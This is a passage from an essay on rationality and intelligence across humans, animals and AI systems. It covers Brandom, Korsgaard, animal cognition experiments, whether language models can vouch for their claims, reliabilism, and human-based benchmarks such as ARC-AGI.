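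This game requires little logic. Brandom thinks that many inferences are good just because of what their words mean. Anyone who understands "north" and "south" can infer "Paris is north of Lyon" from "Lyon is south of Paris" without first stating a general rule that connects the two words. *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* describes an influential rival picture, on which a good reason supports its conclusion by a logically valid argument, and the meanings of ordinary words only help to supply premises.

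The players in the game need not be human, but each must be able to offer justifications that the others can assess. This view therefore makes rationality depend on intelligible justification, which accounts based on coherence or fit do not require.

### Stepping back from an impulse

In Brandom's game, somebody else asks for the reason. Immanuel Kant and his modern follower Christine Korsgaard think a rational being can also ask herself for reasons. Kant wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act on its idea of a law. For example, a debtor may repay a loan because she thinks people should keep their promises. Kant meant this to apply to rational beings in general, and early in his career he speculated about the minds of inhabitants of other planets.

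Korsgaard explains the ability as a kind of distance from one's own desires and perceptions. A thirsty hiker who wants to drink from a stream can notice the desire and ask whether it is really a reason to drink, given the dead sheep upstream. When a stick looks bent where it enters the water, she can likewise ask whether its appearance is a reason to believe it is bent. "The reflective mind cannot settle for perception and desire," Korsgaard writes in a passage that *Reflective deliberation* quotes.

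Nobody could examine every impulse like this. A driver who brakes for a child has no time to ask whether she should, and by the standard of fit she would be foolish to try. Korsgaard can reply that being rational requires only the ability to ask, which the driver still has.

A harder problem is where the questions stop. If the hiker needs a reason to trust her thirst, she seems to need another reason to trust that one. Korsgaard thinks the questions end with commitments a person could not give up without ceasing to be herself, and ultimately with her identity as a being that needs reasons. Critics object that those commitments would then have authority over her without her having endorsed them on reflection, even though on Korsgaard's view nothing counts as a reason for a person until she has endorsed it.

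### Reasoning to win an argument

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have a different explanation of why people reflect. In a 2011 article and a 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*, they argue that reasoning evolved to help people persuade each other and to help listeners decide whose claims to accept, rather than to help people improve their own beliefs in private. This would explain why people easily think of arguments for their own opinions and rarely look for arguments against them. The bias does little harm when opponents will supply the other side, though it is a serious fault in a judge.

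If Mercier and Sperber are right, people should reason better when they argue together than when they think alone. They point to experiments with a puzzle invented by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side? Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, and nothing behind the 4 could.

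In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave Wason's puzzle to 143 American students. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% chose the right cards. The other 111 worked in 20 groups of five or six, and 75% of the groups chose the right cards.

Bigger groups are more likely to include someone who can solve the puzzle, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. If a group succeeded whenever at least one member would have succeeded alone, a 9% success rate for individuals would give about 40% for groups. This estimate is rough because only three of the 32 individuals succeeded, and the true rate might be higher. If it were 20%, about 70% of groups would include someone who could solve the puzzle, which is close to the groups' success rate in the experiment. Even then, that person would have to persuade several others to give up a tempting answer, and they would have to recognise that her argument was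 better than theirs.

This theory challenges the view that all intelligence requires explicit reasoning. If people give reasons because they live among others who may be mistaken or dishonest, a solitary creature could be very capable without giving any. AlphaZero, for example, doesn't need to persuade anyone when it chooses a move.

But a theory about why an ability evolved does not show that the ability has no other use. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's last theorem mostly alone for seven years, and it is hard to believe that his reasoning was useless to him until he had an audience. Mercier and Sperber could answer that he was anticipating other mathematicians' objections, and that he found a serious gap in his proof only after a colleague checking it asked about a step.

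### Can an animal doubt its evidence?

Many philosophers who tie rationality to reflection also think that reflection needs language, which would exclude all nonhuman animals from rationality. Melis and Monsó disagree, though they accept that animals often respond to evidence without thinking about it. A thirsty gazelle may see no predators and believe that a waterhole is safe, then hear a rustle in the bushes and change its mind. To do this, the gazelle only has to think about predators, not about how good its evidence is.

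Melis and Monsó suggest testing whether animals can do more by studying how they react when something discredits their evidence. Suppose Amy tells you that it is raining. If you look out and see that it isn't, you have evidence against what she said. If you learn instead that Amy is unreliable, you know nothing new about the weather, but you have a reason to give her word less weight. Philosophers call this a higher-order reason, because it is a reason about another reason. Melis and Monsó argue that an animal could respond to such a reason only by identifying a piece of information as evidence and judging it likely to mislead, which is a basic form of reflection.

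Melis and Monsó think some animals may already have passed such a test. In 2015 Akiko Takaoka and colleagues reported an experiment in which a person first pointed dogs to the container that held food, then misled them by pointing to an empty one, and then pointed correctly again. The dogs tended to ignore the person after being misled, but they tended to follow the pointing when a new person did it in the last stage. Melis and Monsó say this fits a thought like "that informant is unreliable, but this one isn't".

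Niederl and Virányi sympathise with the conclusion but reject the evidence for it. In the middle stage, the dogs repeatedly followed one person's pointing and found nothing. The dogs may simply have stopped associating that person's pointing with food, whereas they had no bad experiences with the new person. An animal usually learns that a source is unreliable by being misled several times, and those experiences can also change its habits. Niederl and Virányi call this difficulty the Acquisition Problem.

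They also raise it against an experiment with chimpanzees. Carla Krachun and colleagues put a large grape behind a lens that made it look small, and a small grape behind a lens that made it look large. All the chimpanzees learned to choose the grape that looked smaller. Melis and Monsó take this as a sign that the chimpanzees could distinguish how a thing looks from how it is. Niederl and Virányi reply that the chimpanzees could have learned to avoid whatever looked bigger in the boxes. This reply is less convincing than their account of the dogs. As Melis and Monsó point out, chimpanzees usually need hundreds of attempts to learn to choose a smaller reward in order to get a larger one, and Niederl and Virányi do not explain why the chimpanzees would learn to avoid the bigger-looking grape so much faster.

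Niederl and Virányi propose a better test, in which an animal can fetch food through a clear tunnel or an opaque one. Normally it has no reason to prefer either, but the opaque tunnel is the better choice when a competitor is watching. The animal would learn about the food, the tunnels and the competitor separately. The researchers would then look at its first choice when all three came together, because it could not yet have formed a habit for that situation.

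A sceptic could still deny that choosing the opaque tunnel showed reflection. An animal with a model of the world could predict that the competitor will take food it can see, and that the competitor cannot see into the opaque tunnel. The animal could then choose the tunnel that leads to a meal without thinking of anything as a reason. The test would distinguish planning from habit, which is easier than distinguishing reflection from planning.

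In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agents by how far each has developed a range of capacities, so they don't have to draw a single dividing line. The range starts with representing the environment and pursuing goals, and its more sophisticated capacities include self-reflection and regulating oneself by norms. On their approach, a dog could be a much better planner than a robotic vacuum cleaner and still be unable to question its own reasons.

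### Can a machine answer for what it says?

Unlike the parrot, most language models can give a sensible answer when asked what follows from a ball's being red or what would count against it. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses Brandom's theory to argue that the extreme complexity of neural networks does not stop AI systems from being rational agents. On this view, a system can enter the space of reasons if it can play the game of giving and asking for them. This seems fair as far as complexity goes, since we accept other people's reasons without understanding their neurons.

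Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, replies that language models only behave as if they followed rules. The distinction between following a rule and merely behaving as if one did comes from Wittgenstein, and Saul Kripke gave an example of it. Suppose a machine has always added correctly and then gives 5 as the answer to 68 + 57. If the machine's rule is just whatever pattern its answers fit, this is not a mistake, because its answers fit a pattern in which 68 + 57 is 5. We can call it a mistake only if there is a standard the machine was supposed to meet. Sambrotta concludes that sophisticated behaviour can never be enough for following rules, because a speaker also needs a certain standing among other speakers, with commitments that they hold her to.

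Sparrow (2025) argues in *The Testimony Gap* that responsibility explains why a community could not give a machine this standing. To assert something is to act, and if nobody can hold a machine responsible for its actions, it cannot vouch for what it says as a witness does. A Canadian tribunal faced this problem in practice in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

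Mohiz Muhammad tested a language model's explanations by making it use more morally loaded words and by giving it a finding that contradicted one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but "it does not cleanly own withdrawals". This is one person's test, so it is weak evidence about language models in general. Some of the trouble may also be easy to fix. Developers can give a model a memory so that it can stand by what it said in earlier conversations, though it is harder to give it something to lose when it turns out to be wrong.

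A model may also defend an answer fluently with reasons that had nothing to do with producing it, as Claude did when it described carrying the one. How much this matters depends on the version of the view. On Brandom's account, a student who guesses a theorem and later finds a good proof is entitled to assert it, however she first came to believe it. But Niederl and Virányi define responding to a reason as recognising that it favours an action and acting *because* of this. By that definition, a defence invented afterwards doesn't show that the agent responded to the reason.

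People can test whether a stated reason is connected to a decision without understanding the mechanism that produced the decision. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. The bank can submit the same application with higher and higher incomes. If the program refuses every time and still gives low income as the reason, income did not determine the refusal.

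### Is being dependable enough?

Some philosophers think that requiring reasons is too demanding even for people. Reliabilists, most famously Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief can be knowledge because a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can defend it. A toddler knows that her mother is in the room, though she could not justify the claim. A standard example is the expert who sorts newly hatched chicks by sex and, in the usual story, is nearly always right but cannot say how she does it. It would be strange to deny that she knows which chicks are male.

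Sellars and Brandom agree that dependability matters, since a person who called things red at random would know nothing about their colour, but they deny that it is sufficient. Brandom also argues, using an example from Goldman, that nobody can say how dependable a process is without choosing the cases on which to judge it. A driver sees a real barn and believes that it is a barn, but the other nine "barns" in the valley are painted fronts that would have fooled him. If we count only the valley, his way of recognising barns is right one time in ten. If we count the whole county, and the rest of it has 990 real barns and no fakes, his method is right 99.1% of the time. We cannot determine which figure to use from facts about the driver's eyes and brain.

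This is a difficulty for reliabilism, but not a reason to distrust every process that nobody can explain. Füchslin and Flumini (2022), in *AI as Arational Intelligence?*, call an agent irrational if it performs badly, and call its ability *arational* if nobody can describe how it works in a way that others can follow and check. The parts of the description must also mean something in terms of the task. A complete list of a network's weights would let anyone copy the network, but it does not meet this requirement because a single weight has no meaning in terms of chicks or loans. The gambler who thinks black is due can explain his method, but it is irrational. The chick sorter and a well-trained network do their jobs well by arational means.

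People rely on arational abilities even in the most rigorous subjects. Füchslin and Flumini point out that mathematicians usually guess a theorem before they prove it, and cannot state the rules by which they guess. They can publish the proof for others to check, but not the process that led them to it.

Some abilities may be arational only because nobody has yet found the right description of them. Nanda and colleagues' network for clock arithmetic would have counted as arational until they worked out that it was adding rotations. Füchslin and Flumini ask whether every ability has such a description, and suggest grammar as a possible exception. People can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones very reliably, but attempts to write down the rules have produced only approximations.

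Füchslin and Flumini argue that for machine learning it is enough to be able to explain to others how a system learned its task. Parents can teach a child to ride a bicycle without being able to say exactly how they balance on one. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because KataGo's developers knew how they had trained it and still did not foresee that it would ignore an encircled ring of stones.

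A hatchery owner who checks 1,000 of the expert's chicks and finds 980 sorted correctly has a good reason to trust her, and can give that reason to anyone who asks. The same goes for a doctor who has tested a network on 1,000 patients. In both cases the reason belongs to the person who did the checking, and it covers only cases like those in the test. If the hatchery switches to a new breed, the expert cannot tell the owner whether the feature she relies on is still there, so he will have to check another batch.

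## Is the human mind a fair yardstick?

The hatchery owner can check the expert's answers because he can find out which chicks are male. Researchers have no such answer key for intelligence, so they usually compare an animal or a machine with people. If human thinking is only one kind among many, this comparison can go wrong in two ways. A capable system may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, or it may pass while lacking other abilities that people who pass nearly always have.

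### One corner of a larger space

The British philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed in 1984 that researchers map "the space of possible minds". Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, explains that this space includes the minds that have evolved on Earth, those that could have evolved but never did, extraterrestrial minds, and any that engineers might build.

Sloman, in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, connects each design for a mind with a niche, the set of requirements it meets. A bee and a baboon meet different requirements, so we learn little about either by ranking them on one scale. Sloman expects possible artificial designs to vary even more than biological ones, because fewer constraints apply. He also doubts that people know their own minds well enough to use them as a standard. He suggests that introspection may give us as primitive an account of the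 mind as the theory of earth, air, fire and water gave of the physical world.

In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many. An infinite number of minds doesn't by itself make the human mind unusual, because many of them could differ only in trivial ways. Two copies of a program that store different numbers are different pieces of software, but nobody would call them different kinds of mind.

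In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky pictured humanity as a tiny dot on a map of possible minds. He considered only minds that a trillion bits can describe, but there are about 2 to the power of a trillion of those, so any claim that all minds do something has that many chances to be false.

The number of possible minds would be decisive if each were a separate chance for a claim about minds to be false, but general laws can hold for all of them at once. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every given program, whether it stops, so no mind can either if minds are programs. The theorem of Richens and colleagues about agents that achieve distant goals also applies to every agent that meets its assumptions, however strange. Yudkowsky's argument works better against people who predict what a machine will do by imagining themselves in its place.

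### An idealised human

Psychologists who study animals have argued about the human yardstick for much longer than AI researchers have. One worry is the choice of tasks. Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal: "It seems highly unfair to ask if a squirrel can count to ten". Counting plays little part in a squirrel's life, and de Waal would rather test animals on what they specialise in.

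Buckner's *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* focuses more on definitions. His main example is theory of mind, the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees have had some success at taking account of what a rival can see when competing for food, but have mostly failed at cooperative tasks. Some researchers think success in competition is enough for a theory of mind. Sceptics such as Daniel Povinelli say that an animal must be able to reason about mental states across very different situations. Both sides agree about what the chimpanzees did, so more experiments of the same kind won't settle the disagreement.

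Povinelli also concedes that people seldom reason this way in everyday life. Buckner therefore accuses the sceptics of "anthropofabulation", which means defining a mental ability by the human level of it and exaggerating what humans usually do.

He adds that an animal may not need to be very accurate. Suppose a low-ranking monkey runs away whenever it suspects that a dominant one is angry. It loses 100 points if it stays when the anger is real, and 1 point if it runs for nothing. If only five in a hundred suspicions are correct, it loses 95 points by always running, compared with 500 by never running. An experimenter might conclude from the 95 false alarms that the monkey cannot recognise anger, although it would do much worse if it ignored its suspicions.

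Buckner recommends comparing definitions by how many cases they cover and how much we can learn from them about each case. A definition that only the best human reasoning satisfies leaves out most of what people do. He also takes a rule from David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century that if people and animals share a mental operation, the same explanation must apply to both. Hume complained that philosophers' theories required a subtlety of thought beyond even "children and the common people in our own species". Someone who wants to know what makes humans unusual may still need a demanding definition. Buckner accepts that purpose but sees no reason for everyone else to use the term in the same way.

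*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* makes the same charge against critics of neural networks, who complain that networks need too much data, misread slightly altered images and cannot explain their decisions. The charge seems to apply especially to the last complaint. People often explain their choices by describing careful reasoning they never did, so Claude's false account of carrying the one is a fault it shares with us.

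### Failing for an incidental reason

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for ignoring the possibility that something incidental made a model fail. The dispute over letter puzzles shows how hard it can be to judge whether a failure was incidental. In one such puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, so MNO becomes MNQ because the last letter moves forward two places. Lewis and Mitchell's version used a shuffled alphabet. If that alphabet begins h, q, d, m, b, x, k, t and hqd becomes hqb, then mbx becomes mbt, because t is two places after x.

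A score that records only right and wrong answers cannot distinguish between two mistakes that would mean different things here. A model that answers mbz has probably fallen back on the ordinary alphabet, in which z is two places after x. That would support Lewis and Mitchell, who doubted the models' grasp of analogy. A model that answers mbk has probably found the rule but moved one place instead of two, which would support Webb and colleagues, who blamed counting.

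Lewis and Mitchell checked that the models could name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet. Webb and colleagues answered that moving further than one place also requires counting. People have to keep track of their place too, but Millière and Rathkopf point out that people can look back at the alphabet on the page. When Webb's team let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the shuffled problems about as well as people did. This is fairly good evidence that counting was the obstacle, though the code could also have helped the model find the rule.

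A model may also fail because it stops too soon. Millière and Rathkopf gave Geiping's looped model a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, "but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". The model favoured "jars" for the blank after a few passes through its loop, but after more passes it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Someone who tested only the shorter setting might have concluded that the model couldn't understand the sentence.

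To stop researchers from explaining away every failure in this way, Millière and Rathkopf count a failure against a system's competence only when it comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes. Applying this test to the letter puzzles would mean finding out whether the model had worked out the rule before it lost count.

### Dismissing a method because no human uses it

Millière and Rathkopf also describe the opposite case, in which a model succeeds and critics refuse to give it credit. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a method cannot be general if it differs from the human one. Nanda and colleagues' network is a counterexample because it adds by rotation, and this method works for every pair of numbers on its clock.

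Millière and Rathkopf use grammar as an example from current research. Many linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition deny that language models are competent at syntax, because models learn statistically to predict the next word. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers have found signs that models represent how phrases nest inside one another, even if they compute this differently from the way linguistic theories propose. If competence at syntax meant having the human mechanism, no experiment on a machine could show that it was competent. They also warn researchers against being too quick to see human-like processes in a network, since a pattern that looks familiar may play no part in what the network does.

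An unfamiliar method can still deserve suspicion, as KataGo's does when rings of stones are in danger. But the evidence against KataGo's method is that it loses games, and a method people found more natural could have had a similar weakness.

Gardner and Baulin (2025) argue in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* that even the word "agent" brings in human assumptions, and that "beliefs" and "goals" are loose interpretations of mathematical operations. They also note that some formal definitions of an agent would include thermostats and even soap bubbles. That is a problem for those definitions, but it isn't a reason to stop talking about goals. As Dennett argued, attributing goals to a chess program helps people predict its moves, even though those moves also come from mathematical operations.

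### Why measure intelligence against people?

The best-known defence of a human yardstick is *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by the AI researcher François Chollet, which separates intelligence from skill. Developers can give a system skill by supplying more data or building in more knowledge. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks, so a chess tablebase has no intelligence despite its perfect skill.

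Chollet argues that no system could be intelligent about every possible problem. He relies on results from the 1990s known as the "no free lunch" theorems, and a simple case shows the idea. A program sees the digits 0, 0, 0 and has to predict whether the next one will be 0 or 1. If all sequences are equally likely, half of those that begin with three zeros continue with a 0 and half with a 1, so no method can do better than guessing. A program can do better only where some sequences are likelier than others, and a method that suits one such world will do badly in another. Any test therefore has to favour some range of problems. (Legg and Hutter's universal measure, for instance, favours simple environments.)

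People are specialists too. They are good at drawing a short route through dots scattered on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited dot. Chollet concludes that a useful test should cover the range of problems humans can handle and include a description of the knowledge it assumes.

His argument proves that a test needs some frame of reference, but the frame doesn't have to be human. A biologist could build a test around the problems that crows face. Humans are a more practical choice because they are the best-studied example of an intelligence that copes with many kinds of problem, and because most people want machines that can deal with human problems. Language models also learn from human text, which is why Clark expected machines to end up with concepts like ours.

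Millière and Rathkopf reply that research can start from human abilities without using them as the standard. They borrow the idea of an "investigative kind" from the philosopher Ali Boyle. A researcher might look for something like human memory in a language model, find a mechanism that only partly resembles it, and revise her list of abilities to fit. After enough such revisions, the list might fit machines better than it fits people.

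Changing categories as researchers learn is a good way to explore an unfamiliar system. But Chollet wants scores that can be compared from one year to the next, which requires the scale to stay the same.

### How the human-based tests have fared

Chollet's own test, ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and makes the same change to a new one. The change might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow, for example. The puzzles require only what a young child knows about objects, numbers and shapes, so wide reading gives little advantage.

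Early language models solved almost none of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI. After models had caught up with people on that version, Chollet and his colleagues released a harder one, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. At least two people had solved each of its puzzles, while the leading models solved very few. By September 2026, models were scoring close to the maximum on it as well.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the aim and the controls. People can solve all of the games, but at first no leading model scored even 1%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published two scores for OpenAI's newest model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects any model to the games, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features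 for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models.

Which score is fairer to Astra depends on what the test is meant to measure. If keeping track of a long game is incidental, the higher score is a better guide to Astra's competence, as GPT-4's score with code may have been in the letter puzzles. But if learning a new game includes remembering what happened, the special software did part of what the test was meant to measure.

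Neither score fully measures intelligence in Chollet's sense, which depends on how much experience a system needed to reach its score. A child has had a few years of life, while Astra has a training history that outsiders cannot inspect and that may include many similar games. The results are still evidence against reading the early scores as a sign of a lasting human advantage, since the best comparable score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months.

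### Crows, octopuses and a chimpanzee

Other animals provide evidence about whether human abilities are unique to us. The last common ancestor of mammals and birds lived more than 300 million years ago and probably had a small, simple brain. New Caledonian crows nevertheless make hooked tools from twigs. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported in 2001 that after being watched hiding food, scrub jays move it to a new place once they are alone, but only if they have stolen food from other birds. Birds do these things without the six-layered cortex of mammals.

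Octopuses are even more distant from us. Their line split from ours more than 500 million years ago, and most of their neurons are in their arms. Some carry coconut shells across the seabed and later use them as shelter.

These cases support both sides. Similar abilities evolved in very different brains, which is evidence against tying an ability to the human way of producing it. But if tool use and planning evolved more than once, they are probably useful to many kinds of creature, as Minsky would expect, and a test based on them is less arbitrary than Yudkowsky's dot suggests. The evidence may be biased, however, because scientists tend to look for abilities they admire in themselves, so an octopus might have talents that nobody has thought to test.

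Animals also appear to beat people at some tasks. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed a young chimpanzee called Ayumu five numerals on a screen for about a fifth of a second and then covered them. He touched the places where they had been, in the right order, about 80% of the time. University students managed about 40%. But Ayumu had practised a great deal, and when two people later practised as well, they matched him. Lampinen found the same problem in the comparison of people and language models on nested clauses, except that there the people had practised and the models had not.

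### Comparing mistakes

Two systems with the same score may still get different questions wrong, which is often more informative. Suppose a person and a network each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 pictures and both wrong on about 4, so they would match on 68. If they actually match on 84, they have covered half of the distance between chance and complete agreement:

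(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

In 2020, Robert Geirhos and two colleagues used this measure and found that image networks of different designs tended to fail on the same pictures, while networks and people agreed little more than chance would predict. A 2021 follow-up found that networks trained on far more images agreed more with people, though a substantial gap remained.

Language models make some of the same reasoning mistakes as people. For example, many people accept the argument that all roses need water, all flowers need water, and therefore all roses are flowers. They accept it because the conclusion is true, although it doesn't follow from the premises. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models were also swayed by whether a conclusion was believable. Like people, the models did better on Wason's card puzzle when the rule was realistic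 than when it was about letters and numbers.

Other mistakes look less human. In 2023, Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It was also better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. The first calculation is common online because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but a person with a pencil would find the two about equally easy. In 2024, the same group found that OpenAI's first reasoning model did much better but still showed a weaker version of the pattern.

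Even mistakes that models share with people are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A model may be biased toward believable conclusions because it learned the bias from human writing, or because believable conclusions are usually true and the bias often leads to correct answers. Both explanations could also apply to people.

Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, raises this problem in a more extreme form. They took an existing model with 70 billion weights and trained it further on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, it then predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than models that psychologists had designed for that purpose. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's story, for instance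 by replacing spaceships with flying carpets.

Some psychologists doubted that this made Centaur a model of the human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for several tasks with a request to choose option A, and Centaur still tended to give the answers that people had given to the original task. It had apparently learned to predict human choices from other clues, without always relying on the instructions. Centaur may still usefully predict what people will do in familiar kinds of experiment. But if a system can predict human choices this well and have a memory so unlike ours, human-like answers are a poor guide to what else it can do.

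### What success by other means is worth

Melanie Mitchell, who ran the shuffled-alphabet tests with Martha Lewis, warns in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that exams written for people rest on assumptions that may not hold for machines. Her examples include IQ tests and medical licensing exams. A machine may have memorised similar questions, or found a shortcut that no examiner thought of.

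An examiner who passes a young doctor learns more than the exam measures. Anyone who can answer 200 questions about heart disease can almost certainly also tell when a patient has misheard a question or when two pages of the notes belong to somebody else. The exam doesn't test these abilities because people who can answer its questions nearly always have them. A machine's correct answers are just as correct as the doctor's, and a hospital that wants only answers to questions like those has no reason to care how the machine finds them. But the hospital can infer very little from the machine's score about whether it would catch misheard questions or mixed-up notes, so the hospital would have to test for those separately.
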